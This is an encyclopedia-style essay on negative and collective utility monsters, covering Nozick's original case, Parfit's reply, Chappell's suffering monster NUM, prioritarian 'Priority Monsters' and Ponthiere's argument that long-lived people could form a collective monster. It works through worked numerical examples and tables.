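# Negative and Collective Utility Monsters

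## Nozick's utility monster and two ways of changing it

A utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more well-being from any sacrifice others make than they lose by making it. The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described it in a few lines of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. If such a being existed, utilitarians would apparently have to give it everything. Philosophers have since altered the case in two ways. The negative utility monster starts out in immense suffering, so whatever it receives goes first to relieving pain. The collective utility monster is a group whose members together take almost everything, even if none of them would do so alone.

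### Utility, margins and a cake

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act, rule or policy depends only on the total well-being it produces. The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism* divides the view into four claims: one ought always to promote overall value; only the well-being of individuals makes an outcome good or bad; a given quantity of well-being counts the same whoever has it; and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. The utility monster is mainly a problem for the last claim, aggregation, which involves adding up different individuals' gains and losses.

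Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare or utility, is how well a life goes for the one living it. Some utilitarians count only happiness minus misery, while others count benefits minus burdens more broadly. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that, on either version, how the amounts are distributed among different people makes no moral difference in itself.

Distribution still matters indirectly, because marginal utility, the extra well-being a person gets from one more unit of a resource, usually shrinks as the person gets more. A hundred pounds means a good deal to someone with little money and hardly anything to a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it is why utilitarians so often favour sharing resources out.

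In *Equality of What?*, the economist Sen (1979) used the division of a cake to show how far that support for equality goes. Suppose Ann and Ben share 100 slices, and each gets utility only from their own share. Ben's utility from x slices is √x, so each extra slice adds less than the one before. Ann's is k√x, where k measures how much more utility she gets than Ben from the same amount of cake. A planner who wants the largest total utility keeps moving slices to whoever would gain more from the next one, and stops when both would gain equally. If Ann has a slices and Ben has b, this happens when k/(2√a) = 1/(2√b), or a = k²b.

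| Ann's advantage (k) | Ann's slices | Ben's slices | Total utility | Total if they split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 99 | 1 | 100.5 | 77.8 |

In the first row, the planner reaches equality without aiming at it. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since it depends on everyone having the same utility function, and people plainly do not. The second row matches an example Sen published in 1973, a year before Nozick's book. A "pleasure-wizard" gets twice as much utility from any given income as a disabled person does, so the utilitarian gives the wizard more money as well, and the disabled person ends up with less income and less utility from it. Sen limited his complaint to cases where the person who is worse off in total also gains less from the next pound. Someone who is badly off in total may still gain more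 than others from the next pound, and then the utilitarian favours that person.

With k at 10, Ann is something like a utility monster in a world of two.

A being's baseline is its level of well-being before anyone shares out the resources. In the table both baselines are zero. If we subtract 1,000 from Ann's utility however many slices she gets, she begins in agony. Her gain from each extra slice stays the same, so the planner's equation does not change and she still receives 99 of the 100 slices. She ends at about −900, far worse off than Ben with his single slice. A utilitarian divides the resources according to the gains and ignores the baselines, whereas most people's moral reactions do depend on baselines.

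### The passage and its surroundings

Nozick placed the utility monster in a discussion of animals, though writers usually quote it on its own. The third chapter of his book is about side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to a person, however much good would come of crossing them. His reason for them is that people have separate lives, "and so no one may be sacrificed for others", a line quoted in Reason's review, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. In the section *Constraints and Animals*, he asks what we owe to beings that most people leave outside such protection.

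Among other cases, Nozick asks whether it would be perfectly all right to snap your fingers to some music if you knew that this would, by a strange causal chain, kill 10,000 contented cows. He thinks that animals count for something, and concludes that Americans should not eat them. He then considers a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It lets us use or sacrifice an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss, while side constraints associated with Immanuel Kant protect human beings from any such use. Nozick introduces this position as "too minimal" and soon rejects it, so Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, warns against taking it for his own view, as readers sometimes do.

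One of Nozick's doubts concerns the mixed position's rule that nobody may impose anything on a person for the sake of animals. He asks whether it is really wrong to make a person who did not cause the situation slightly uncomfortable in order to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. He does not answer outright, but suggests that the side constraint may not be absolute when people could be saved from such suffering, and that perhaps it also relaxes, though less, for animals. He is much firmer about the thoroughgoing utilitarian principle that a person should be made to suffer whenever this spares an animal slightly more suffering, which seems to him unacceptably strong even when the one spared is another person.

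Nozick then introduces the monster as an extreme case of the same kind of trade. He writes that utilitarians are embarrassed by the possibility of "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. The theory then seems to require, unacceptably, that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility. He wrote almost nothing else about the monster. He gives no numbers and does not explain what it enjoys. He also does not say how well off it is to begin with, because the definition concerns only gains.

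Two details of Nozick's wording bear on the later variants. He introduces "monsters" in the plural, and uses the singular only when he mentions the monster's maw. His next sentence turns to a group, supposing that people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always getting enough utility from each sacrifice of an animal to greatly outweigh the loss. The mixed position would then require, or at least allow, that people sacrifice animals almost always, and Nozick says we may feel that this makes animals "too subordinate to persons". The devourers here are the whole human species. A reader of the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Num Nums* (2021) made much the same observation, commenting that common sense comes close to holding that utility monsters exist already "and are called homo sapiens".

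So Nozick presented a collective version as well as the individual one from the start, although he aimed it at a different theory. His example also contains something of the negative version, because the 10,000 animals are in excruciating pain and relieving it would be only a small burden on one person. Nozick becomes less confident in side constraints when he considers this case.

### Parfit's reply

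Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who had sent Nozick detailed comments on the manuscript, answered the objection ten years later. He was discussing how many people there should be, and wanted to compare the monster with a huge population he had imagined. His reply starts by distinguishing two kinds of impossible case. A case is technically impossible if we merely lack the means to bring it about, and deeply impossible if it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. Parfit considers Nozick's monster deeply impossible.

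Parfit asks the reader to imagine the case in detail. Several billion people live on starvation rations so that one being can have everything else. A small fraction of that being's resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so this distribution can yield the greatest total utility only if the monster's life is millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. We would have to picture a life a million times as much worth living as that of the luckiest person we know, a difference like the one between the best human life and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He argues that we cannot imagine this "even in the dimmest way", so our horror at the example is poor evidence against utilitarianism.

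The cake arithmetic helps explain such numbers. If one Ann shares the cake with N people like Ben, her share is k²/(k² + N), where k is her advantage. An advantage of 10 gave her 99 per cent when she shared with one Ben, but with eight billion it gives her about one part in eighty million. To get 99 per cent she would then need an advantage of roughly 890,000, and her life would be some eighty billion times as good as that of an ordinary person with an equal share. Other utility curves give other figures. But wherever marginal utility diminishes, the monster has to get more from its last mouthful than a starving person would get from another crust, which is harder to believe when there are more people to feed.

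The same formula suggests that the reply is weaker when the population is small. Against a village of a hundred, an advantage of about 100 would be enough, and the monster's life would be roughly a thousand times as good as a villager's on an equal share. That is still very strange, but far less strange than Parfit's case. Parfit can fairly assume billions of people, since Nozick wrote "we all", but someone who objects to sacrificing the whole world to a monster would presumably object to sacrificing a village too.

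Parfit has a second line of reply for anyone who insists that they can imagine such a life. The monster would be "a god-like being", and in its presence we might begin to doubt that we have a right to equality with it, much as we do not think that lower animals have a right to equality with us. He is cautious about both lines, writing that the reply has "some force" but that even a deep impossibility may be "a partial test" of a moral theory. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) took the stronger position that we cannot test a principle on a case that we cannot even imagine. The earlier, weaker claim seems easier to defend, because we can understand what utilitarianism implies about the monster without being able to picture its life. The doubt is about how much to trust our reaction to the case.

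### What each variant changes

All these comparisons assume that there is only one monster and that its utility starts at zero or above and rises. Each variant drops one of these assumptions.

Chappell changed the baseline in the blog post *Negative Utility Monsters* (2 August 2018), describing a utility monster that begins in arbitrarily massive suffering. The post asked whether anyone had made the argument before, and one commenter thought it was original. Another pointed out that killing the creature would be the quickest way to raise the total, and Chappell agreed that the case has to make it unkillable. He expanded the post into a short article of the same title, which appeared online in the journal *Utilitas* in May 2021. There he calls the creature NUM. It is arbitrarily long-lived and suffers immensely at every moment, and any resource does far more to relieve it than to help anyone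 else. In Sen's terms, it is badly off in total and highly efficient at the margin, a combination that the pleasure-wizard example leaves out. Chappell uses NUM to defend utilitarianism, arguing that giving it the resources looks right.

The name is not quite settled. In a comment on *Num Nums*, the philosopher Philip Swenson wrote that he uses it in teaching for a different creature, so hard to cheer up that nearly all our resources would make it only slightly less miserable. Because it gains so little, a utilitarian would give the resources to others. The creature is a problem for theories that give strong priority to the worst off. Chappell replied that Theron Pummer had a similar idea under the name "Priority Monster", and Swenson thought that name was better.

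The economist Gregory Ponthiere changed the number of beneficiaries. He introduced the term "collective utility monster" in a 2022 working paper, *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*. The published version (Ponthiere 2024) appeared online in *Economics and Philosophy* that November. He defines a collective utility monster as a group that would capture so many resources under utilitarianism that each person outside it would get at most a small fraction of an equal share. His candidate is people who live longer than others.

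In the cake example, a large group of people like Ann can take almost everything from a population in which one Ann would take little. If one Ann with an advantage of 10 joins 10,000 people like Ben, she receives about 1 per cent of the total and the others lose very little. If 10,000 Anns join the same 10,000 Bens, the Anns take 99 per cent, and each Ben is left with about 2 per cent of an equal share. Each Ann still has an advantage of only 10, and her life is nothing like the one Parfit found unimaginable.

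Few authors use either name. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists one citation of Chappell's five-page article, and Ponthiere mentions the article in one footnote. Barta's *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (2021) sorts them into types, some of which he thinks are probably acceptable and others truly monstrous. Most arguments relevant to the two variants come from older debates about priority to the worst off and how much the number of people affected matters, where neither name appears.

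## The negative monster as a defence of utilitarianism

Chappell starts by separating the objections people may have to Nozick's monster. Some may dislike any morality that demands large sacrifices for others, and some may object to violating one person's rights to benefit another. Critics of utilitarianism can make both objections with more ordinary examples. In Chappell's view, the monster case adds a single beneficiary set against everyone else in the world. The objection distinctive to this case is therefore that one being's interests, however great, should never outweigh everybody else's combined, and Chappell argues only against that objection.

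### A monster in agony

Chappell agrees with Parfit that the happy monster is hard to take seriously, because there may be an upper limit to how well one life can go. He first tries to repair the case by spreading the benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life, but he doubts that this is enough. Suppose you could either have fifty more good years for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more good years and instant death. The expected number of years is the same, yet it seems foolish to gamble, so a hundred good years are apparently not worth twice as much as fifty. This may be because the projects that matter most to us fit into a normal lifespan, and later years are only a minor bonus.

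However, the gamble does not show that the value of a life is capped. Each extra good year could add less value than the one before while the total still grew without limit. For example, if the value of a life grew with the square root of its good years, a life a million times as long would be a thousand times as good. A defender of Nozick could then still make the happy monster as well off as the objection requires by giving it a long enough life.

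Suffering seems to have no such limit. *The Ethics of Distribution* (Pummer 2013), a doctoral dissertation, argues that a stay in Hell could always go on for another day as bad as the last, and that the extra day would make the life worse. Chappell relies on the same thought, which he takes from Parfit. Because NUM's agony can last as long as the argument needs, its interests can outweigh everyone else's without anybody having to imagine superhuman bliss. Pummer adds in a footnote that if good and bad lives must either both have limits or both lack them, the lack of a limit on bad lives would mean that good lives have none either, and Nozick's monster would be possible after all. Pummer is not sure that this condition holds.

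To set aside rights and demandingness, Chappell asks who should get a large amount of unowned resources. Whatever would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give NUM a year's relief from torment. A utilitarian would give NUM all the resources, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct, though in his 2018 blog post he went further and said that everyone should agree. If giving NUM everything is correct, one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's, and the distinctive complaint fails as a general principle.

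Chappell then considers a harder case for utilitarianism, in which people already hold the resources and may die if they lose them. He stipulates that there will be no future generations either way, so humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end early so that NUM suffers less. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is now much less obvious, but still finds it defensible. He suggests that our resistance may come from a bias towards the status quo, which favours us only because we happened to start with the resources. Losing one's life is a great harm, he argues, but a smaller one than centuries of torment. The charge of bias seems stronger against people who want to keep spare wealth than against people who would die without what they have. Many of the latter would say that nobody may take what a person needs to live for someone else's benefit, and that claim is about how to treat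 people, regardless of what they started with.

### Why Nozick's case might mislead

If NUM's interests may outweigh everyone else's, it is puzzling that the original monster seems so damning to utilitarianism. Chappell offers two explanations. The first is that readers picture a creature that can only ever be modestly happy, and mistake it for the one Nozick described. They judge that feeding everyone to this creature would be terrible. A utilitarian would agree, because killing everyone to make one contented creature a little happier would greatly reduce total well-being.

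Chappell's other explanation is for readers who insist that they can imagine a being whose gains really would exceed everyone else's losses, and that sacrificing everyone to it still seems wrong. If they accept his verdict about NUM, they need a difference between the two cases, and the obvious one is the baseline. NUM is the worst-off being in existence, whereas Nozick's monster is presumably comfortable already. So their intuition about Nozick's monster may only reflect the familiar conviction that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarians already have answers to that conviction. Some regard a theory built on it as a minor variant of their own, and others treat it as a useful rule of thumb, since resources usually do more good for people who have little.

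Readers' reaction to the monster is no evidence against utilitarianism if they have pictured the wrong creature. But if they are responding to the monster's comfortable baseline, their reaction counts exactly as much as the conviction about the worse off. Pummer reports that many contemporary philosophers consider such convictions a good reason to prefer other theories.

### Ten resources and more

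An anonymous referee gave Chappell a case that tests the argument on a small scale. NUM is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. Ten resources are available, and each would relieve two points of suffering for NUM or one point for anyone else. If NUM gets all ten, everyone ends at −200 and the total is −2,000. If each individual gets one, NUM ends at −218 and the others at −199, for a total of −2,009. Some people nevertheless prefer the equal shares.

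Concern for the worst off cannot be their reason, because giving everything to NUM helps the worst-off individual most and leaves everyone equally well off. They are left with the feeling that one individual should not take everything while nine others go without, which is the complaint Chappell set out to answer. He replies that equal treatment is fair when people have equal needs, but that NUM needs more and gains more. He admits that he may be wrong, but thinks the opposing intuition is too tentative to support a forceful objection. That seems fair in this case, where the sums at stake are small.

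Chappell stops at ten resources, the number at which NUM catches up with the others. The case is more awkward for utilitarians if there are more than ten.

| Resources | NUM if it gets all | Each of the other nine | Total | Total with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −200 | −200 | −2,000 | −2,009 |
| 50 | −120 | −200 | −1,920 | −1,965 |
| 120 | +20 | −200 | −1,780 | −1,888 |

NUM still gains twice as much from each resource, so a utilitarian keeps giving it resources after it has stopped being the worst off. At 110 its suffering is over, and at 120 it is mildly happy while nine others are still in the state they started in. It is now a small version of Nozick's monster, and someone who approved of giving it the first ten resources may well doubt that it should get the last ten. No ceiling on happiness can explain that change of mind, since +20 is an imaginable level. The example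 therefore favours Chappell's baseline explanation over the one based on imagination.

The table also shows a difference between NUM and the original monster. A being that only needs relief can have enough, because at zero pain there is nothing left to relieve. Chappell's stipulations postpone that point. NUM suffers anew at every moment, so a resource that relieves it for a year does nothing for the next, and Chappell can make its life as long as he likes. Without that renewed suffering, NUM would seem less like a monster and more like a patient whose cure takes a lot of resources.

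### Sacrifice and imagination

Nozick's objection may be one of those that Chappell set aside at the start. Nozick was writing about sacrificing some people for others, which he rejected even as a way to prevent slightly greater suffering, and his plural "monsters" fits badly with a complaint about a single individual. On this reading, the wrong is using people up for someone else's benefit, and the number of beneficiaries and their prior happiness matter little. Giving NUM an unowned pile sacrifices nobody, so Nozick could approve of it and keep his objection.

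Chappell's harder case does involve sacrifice, and there he claims only that the utilitarian verdict is defensible. Nozick's own doubts about side constraints concerned slight discomfort for one person, not the death of everyone. NUM challenges Nozick to some extent but does not settle the matter.

Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, gives a different reply to the appeal to imagination. He accepts that we may be unable to grasp how good the monster's life is, but argues that we can still grasp that no amount of goodness for it would be enough. Philosophers say the same about enormous populations. Nobody can picture a trillion people, but we can understand the claim that no number would be enough. Stroppa adds that the monster's life might be quite mundane at each moment, if extending it at the same quality always adds as much value as before.

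This weakens Chappell's first explanation but does not refute it. Someone who judges that no amount would suffice may still be generalising from the modest amounts they can picture. Our intuitions about NUM are less vulnerable to this problem. We presumably cannot properly imagine centuries of torment either, but that failure would lead us to underrate NUM's claim to help, and many people will want to help it anyway.

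### Monsters for theories that favour the worst off

If Nozick's case draws on concern for the worse off, it matters how theories that build in this concern cope with monsters. The most discussed is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it by a formula. If w₁ to w_N are the lifetime well-being levels of N people, the value of the outcome is

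g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where g is strictly increasing, so that more well-being always counts for more, and strictly concave, so that each further point adds less than the one before. Utilitarianism adds up the levels themselves. If three points of well-being pass from someone at 10 to someone at 2, a utilitarian is indifferent and a prioritarian sees an improvement.

Maximin is more extreme. Under this rule, the best outcome is the one in which the worst-off individual does best. The American philosopher John Rawls made a version of it central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Arrow (1973) pointed out that maximin could require society to fund medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if the cost reduces the rest of the population to poverty. This apparently holds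 as long as the others stay above the patients' level.

According to Arrow, Rawls answered that such conflicts will not occur in practice, because in an actual society better prospects for the advantaged continually improve the position of the worst off. Arrow thought this was, on the face of it, clearly false, since a government can cut the top rates of income tax and welfare payments together. He added that if Rawls were right, maximin and maximising the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so the dispute between them would not matter in practice. Arrow's patients, who appeared in print a year before Nozick's monster, are its reverse because they gain very little from what they consume.

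Ordinary prioritarians avoid maximin by letting a large enough benefit to the better off outweigh a small one to the worse off. Pummer's "Priority Monster" is meant to show that they cannot easily stop there. Chappell cites an undated manuscript of that name, and the dissertation sets out the argument in full. A Priority Monster is someone so badly off that the slightest benefit to them would matter more than an enormous benefit to the worst-off person now alive. Pummer gets there by small steps:

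1. Begin with a very large benefit for the worst-off person now alive.
2. Compare it with a slightly smaller benefit for someone much worse off. A prioritarian should prefer this.
3. Repeat the comparison, each time with a slightly smaller benefit and a much worse-off recipient, until the benefit is tiny.

If each benefit is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over along the chain, the tiny benefit at the end is better than the very large one at the beginning. Each step looks as reasonable as the judgements that attract people to prioritarianism. For example, Alfred is in intense pain every day of his life, and Abby's life contains the same pain but lasts far longer. If we could spare either Alfred 365 days of pain or Abby six minutes less than that, helping Abby seems better. To block the conclusion, a prioritarian has to reject a step of this kind, and Pummer finds none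 that looks weaker than the rest.

To see how fast the weights can grow, suppose g(w) = −e^(−w/100), a function invented only for easy arithmetic. One point of relief for someone at −1,000 then weighs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as one point for someone at zero. That point of relief adds about 219 to the total. Because g is −1 at zero and never rises above 0, a person at zero can add no more than 1, however happy they become. The one point of relief therefore outweighs even unlimited happiness for 219 people at zero.

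This monster is not a problem for utilitarians, because it gains too little to justify ruining anyone else. Chappell mentions Pummer's problem only in a footnote, but it strengthens Chappell's case, since it is an objection to prioritarianism, the theory that best explains our different reactions to the two utility monsters. Pummer's main conclusion is only that utilitarian weighting is more plausible than prioritarian weighting in this respect, though it may be less plausible in others.

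A compromise between maximin and finite weights is hard to find even when nobody suffers. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne assume that nobody's level falls below zero and consider two modest demands. First, a gain for a worst-off person should outweigh sufficiently small losses to any number of the best off. Second, large enough gains for everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person. They prove that no ranking can meet both demands along with three standard conditions, including that copying every person in two populations the same number of times never changes which population is better.

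### A cap on one life's value

Stroppa comes to prioritarianism from the other direction, looking for a way to avoid the happy monster. The Monstrous Conclusion is the claim that for any population, however large and flourishing, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. The comparison is between two possible populations, so nobody loses anything to the monster, and the monster lives alone, so there is no inequality. Stroppa still finds the claim deeply counterintuitive, and shows that ranking populations by either total or average well-being implies it. Nozick makes a similar point immediately after the monster passage, remarking that maximising average utility would allow a person to kill everyone else if that made him ecstatic.

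Stroppa's remedy is a function g that keeps rising but never reaches some upper limit. If the limit is 1 and an excellent life counts for 0.5, two excellent lives are better than any single life could be. This implies that for any small benefit to one person, there is a level of well-being so high that no benefit to someone at that level, however large, would matter more. Stroppa admits that this is hard to accept, but argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must accept something like it. Suppose a population starts out worse than some monster and improves by small steps until it is at least as good as any monster, while the monster also improves vastly at every step. The population can become at least as good as the monster only if, at some step, its small improvement counts for at least as much as the monster's vast one.

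The cap does nothing about suffering. Take any level a and draw the tangent to g there. Its slope s is positive, because g is strictly increasing and concave, and a concave curve never rises above its tangent. So for every level w,

g(w) ≤ g(a) + s(w − a).

As w falls without limit, the right-hand side does too, so g(w) also falls without limit. If there is no worst possible life, a single life can therefore have arbitrarily large negative value, whatever the cap on its positive value. Adding 1 to the invented function above sets the cap at 1 and gives a life at w = 0 a value of zero. One life at about −2,330 is then as bad as eight billion lives at −100. Under utilitarianism, the single life would have to be at −800 billion to be as bad.

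Other functions give less extreme figures. With −ln(1 + e^(−w/100)), which also has a cap and no floor, a point at −1,000 counts only about twice as much as a point at zero, because the weights level off at very low welfare. Pummer discusses theories of this kind and objects that they abandon the judgement about Alfred and Abby in the cases where the suffering is worst. A function with a floor would have to flatten out at the bottom, so a point of relief would count for less and less as a life became worse, and a being in NUM's condition would have almost no claim to help.

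## The collective monster as a stronger objection

Parfit doubted that any single life could be good enough to justify starving billions of people for its sake. Ponthiere thinks this doubt rests on a mistake about what makes a being a utility monster. He adds that the monster need not be a single being, and that a large group of people with recognisably human lives might qualify.

### Margins and levels

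Ann kept her 99 slices of cake even when she began in agony. Ponthiere makes the same point with two graphs. In one, the monster eats nearly everything but still ends up worse off than its victim. He concludes that only a monster's marginal utility matters, not its level of well-being, and calls this a purely marginalist account. Barta had also defined the monster by its marginal utility.

Nozick's definition supports them because it mentions only gains and losses. Stroppa's monster needs a very high level of well-being, but his comparisons involve no resources to divide.

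However, the marginalist account does not by itself refute Parfit, because we can restate his argument in terms of gains. Even the monster's last mouthful must benefit it at least as much as another crust would benefit a starving person. If the monster holds the shares of eight billion people, its total gain is therefore at least eight billion times the value of one share at that rate. A being can gain that much by rising to an unimaginably high level of well-being or, like Chappell's NUM, by rising from an unimaginably low one. Moving A's curve down a little makes neither easier to believe.

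In a footnote, Ponthiere agrees with Parfit that a lone monster cannot exist and objects only to Parfit's reason. He needs more than one monster to escape Parfit's reply altogether.

### From one monster to a group

On the strictest definition, a utility monster takes the whole resource, because it gains more from the last unit than anyone else would gain from their first. Ponthiere finds this too narrow, since someone who leaves the others a little seems just as monstrous. Ann, in the cake example, also leaves some for the others, however large her advantage. Ponthiere therefore calls someone an S-utility monster if a utilitarian would give each ordinary person at most a fraction S of an equal share, and the monster all the rest, where S is at least 0 and less than 1.

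This definition fails if the monster has a duplicate. Suppose two Anns, each with an advantage of 10, share 100 slices with one Ben. Each Ann gets about 49.75 slices and Ben gets half a slice, down from a whole slice when there was only one Ann. Ben is worse off, yet neither Ann is now an S-utility monster, because the other Ann receives as much as she does.

Ponthiere repairs this by dividing the population into N ordinary people and a group of O people who all have the same, more sensitive utility function. If the total resource is X, an equal share is X/(N + O). The group is an S-collective utility monster if a utilitarian would leave each ordinary person at most S times that share. In symbols, the condition is

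U_m′([X − NSX/(N + O)]/O) ≥ U_j′(SX/(N + O)),

where U_m′ is the marginal utility of a member of the group and U_j′ that of an ordinary person. On the right, an ordinary person has exactly S times an equal share. On the left, the members of the group have split everything else evenly. If the inequality holds, giving the ordinary people any more would not increase the total.

When O is 1, this is the earlier definition. When O is larger, each member holds only part of the pile, so her marginal utility has not fallen as far and the condition is easier to meet. A group can therefore be a monster even if none of its members would be one alone.

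He puts no limit on the size of the group, which may even be the majority. He admits that the word "monster" suggests something rare, but argues that Nozick's complaint about making some people suffer to spare others more suffering does not depend on how many benefit. Chappell answered only the complaint about a single beneficiary, so if this reading of Nozick is correct, NUM leaves part of the objection unanswered. Under Ponthiere's measure, a group does not become a monster merely by being large and consuming a lot in total, because S concerns what each ordinary person has left.

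### People who live longer

Ponthiere's candidates are people with long lives. Suppose N people live for a normal span, counted as one period, and O people live K times as long, with K greater than 1. Everyone gets the same utility, U, from a given amount of consumption in a period. Lifetime well-being is the sum of utility over the periods lived, with no discount for later ones. Resources do not affect how long anyone lives.

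An ordinary person who receives x in total has a lifetime utility of U(x). A long-lived person does best to spread the same x evenly over K periods and gets K·U(x/K). Their marginal utilities are U′(x) and U′(x/K), and the second is larger because x/K is smaller than x. The long-lived person has to stretch the same amount over more years, so an extra unit does more good. The rest follows in a few steps:

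1. A utilitarian equalises the marginal utilities. If each ordinary person gets x, each long-lived person must therefore get Kx.
2. The whole resource is then X = Nx + OKx, so x = X/(N + OK).
3. Dividing by an equal share, X/(N + O), shows that each ordinary person has the fraction (N + O)/(N + OK) of an equal share.
4. This fraction is at most S exactly when K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1)N/O.

The result holds for any utility curve with diminishing marginal utility, and the amount to be divided makes no difference.

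His real-world example is Australia, where the median age at death is about 84 for women and 78 for men. He splits the population into those who die before the median age and those who die after it. The first half die at about 65 on average and the second at about 90, so K is roughly 1.4. Each shorter-lived Australian would then have 2/2.4, or about 83 per cent, of an equal share. Long-lived Australians are therefore an S-collective utility monster for S of about 0.83 or more.

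Much longer lives are necessary for anything that looks like a monster's share:

| Make-up of the population | K that leaves ordinary people half an equal share | K that leaves them a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary people for each long-lived person | 102 | 910 |
| Equal numbers | 3 | 19 |
| 10 long-lived people for each ordinary person | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| Limit as the long-lived group grows | 2 | 10 |

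If the ordinary half of a population live to 65, a K of 19 means the other half live to 1,235. Adding long-lived people lowers the threshold, but never below 1/S. With the Australian K of 1.4, the shorter-lived would keep more than 71 per cent of an equal share however many long-lived people there were.

Ponthiere mentions the philosopher David Lewis's imaginary Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but would not be a monster on his own in a large population. A society of Methuselahs could be a monster collectively. If a normal life lasts 80 years, K is about 12, and ordinary people would get less than a tenth of an equal share once Methuselahs outnumbered them by a little over four to one. This would be true even if the Methuselahs' lives were no better than ours from year to year.

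### The same amount for every year

The utilitarian division gives a long-lived person K times as much for a life K times as long, so everyone receives the same amount for each year they live. This holds even in the extreme case where K is 19. The short-lived then get a tenth of an equal lifetime share, but in any year when both groups are alive, they eat as well as the long-lived. Ben, by contrast, watches Ann eat nearly the whole cake.

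The result therefore depends on measuring shares over whole lives. If we measured them per year, longevity could never turn a group into a monster. But Leroux and Ponthière (2009) had already made a case for the lifetime measure in *Utilitarianism and unequal longevities*, without mentioning monsters. In their simplest example, one person lives for one period and another for two. If each has half the resources, the long-lived person can spend a quarter of the total in each period. A utilitarian instead allots a third to each period of each life, so the short-lived person gets one third and the long-lived person two thirds.

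Suppose there are 12 units of resources and utility in each period is the square root of consumption. An equal split gives the short-lived person a lifetime utility of 2.45 and the long-lived person 3.46, while the utilitarian division gives them 2 and 4. The short-lived person, who has already lost half a lifetime, also gets fewer resources than under an equal split. Leroux and Ponthière describe such people as penalised twice, "once by Nature and once by Bentham". They trace the problem to adding up utility across time as well as across people, which makes one life of two periods count the same as two lives of one period.

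Their remedy is to count a long life as something its owner consumes. If the planner credits the long-lived person with 3 extra units in each period, 3 real units per period count as 6, matching a short-lived person who gets 6, and their totals are equal again. A larger credit would favour the short-lived person. A utilitarian who wants to compensate people for a short life seems to need some such correction. The later journal version of *Utilitarianism and unequal longevities* (2013) allows for uncertain lifespans and a broader class of preferences, and finds that classical utilitarianism still does not, in general, redistribute towards the short-lived.

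The equal yearly amount may well be unfair to people who die young, but it hardly seems monstrous. A person who lives to 90 needs more dinners than one who dies at 65, much as a tall person needs somewhat more food than a short one, an inequality that Barta considers trivial. People who did not know how long they would live would also have good reason to choose a steady income for life over a fixed sum that might run out. People who die young mostly lack years, which the planner in this example cannot give them.

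### How little is too little?

Ponthiere notes that calling long-lived Australians a monster at S = 0.83 counts as an objection to utilitarianism only if we add a moral judgement about how small a share is too small. Most people would not regard 83 per cent of an equal share as too small. If we reserve the word "monster" for cases where ordinary people keep less than a tenth, he says, long-lived people are not monsters under realistic conditions.

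Ponthiere was bolder in the abstract of the 2022 working paper, where he concluded that, with so many people now reaching very old ages, Nozick's objection had turned out to be "most relevant for real-world aging societies". The published article keeps part of this argument, contrasting modern populations with earlier ones in which very few people lived long.

That contrast depends on where one draws the line between short and long lives. In an invented population, half of all children die at an average age of 5 and everyone else lives to an average of 55. K is then 11, and each child who dies has one sixth of an equal lifetime share, far less than a shorter-lived Australian. By this measure, populations with high child mortality come closest to having a collective monster. But nobody would say that the adults preyed on the dead children by living and eating for another fifty years. S can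 therefore be low even when the division seems quite innocent, and a stricter threshold will not remove the difficulty.

Ponthiere acknowledges that the threshold would not have interested Nozick, who rejects any transfer justified by the recipient's larger gain, even one that leaves the other person with 99 per cent of an equal share. The formal account captures a different complaint, that people end up with too little.

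The group version succeeds as a reply to Parfit where the marginalist account alone did not, because it divides the enormous total gain among many people, none of whom needs an unimaginable life. The 10,000 Anns would be far more disturbing than the Methuselahs, since they consume more than others in the same year. But the example is weak because Ponthiere does not argue that any large group of people is like them. Ponthiere's article appeared in a 2025 journal issue, and no reply seems to have been published since.

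### Humans and other animals

Humanity may be a better real candidate for a utility monster. *Humans are utility monsters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the objection to the people who make it. It imagines a monster that gets more out of life because its brain is more highly developed, and a million lesser creatures that live only to serve it. Multiplying everything by nine billion gives nine billion monsters and 9 × 10¹⁵ other creatures, which is the right order of magnitude for humans and ants. Nozick used his "utility devourers" against a theory, whereas the post is about actual behaviour. It observes that when people consider building a hydroelectric dam, nobody adds up the losses of all the squirrels in the valley.

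Most of us would also save one human being over any number of nematodes. According to the post, people who think so have the wrong complaint about utilitarianism, and should worry instead that a utilitarian might let the human die to save enough nematodes.

This is a fair point against anyone who finds it absurd in itself that some creatures should take nearly everything. But it does not show that humans are a collective utility monster in Ponthiere's sense, which would require the last unit of resources a person consumes to produce at least as much well-being as it would for an animal living on what we leave. This is plausible if the animal is a nematode, which may feel nothing, but much less plausible if it is a caged hen. A little more space might matter far more to the hen than slightly cheaper eggs matter to the people who buy them. Humans already have so much that diminishing marginal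 utility counts against us. A utilitarian who counted hens properly would probably take resources away from us, so common practice may be more objectionable than what utilitarianism would recommend.

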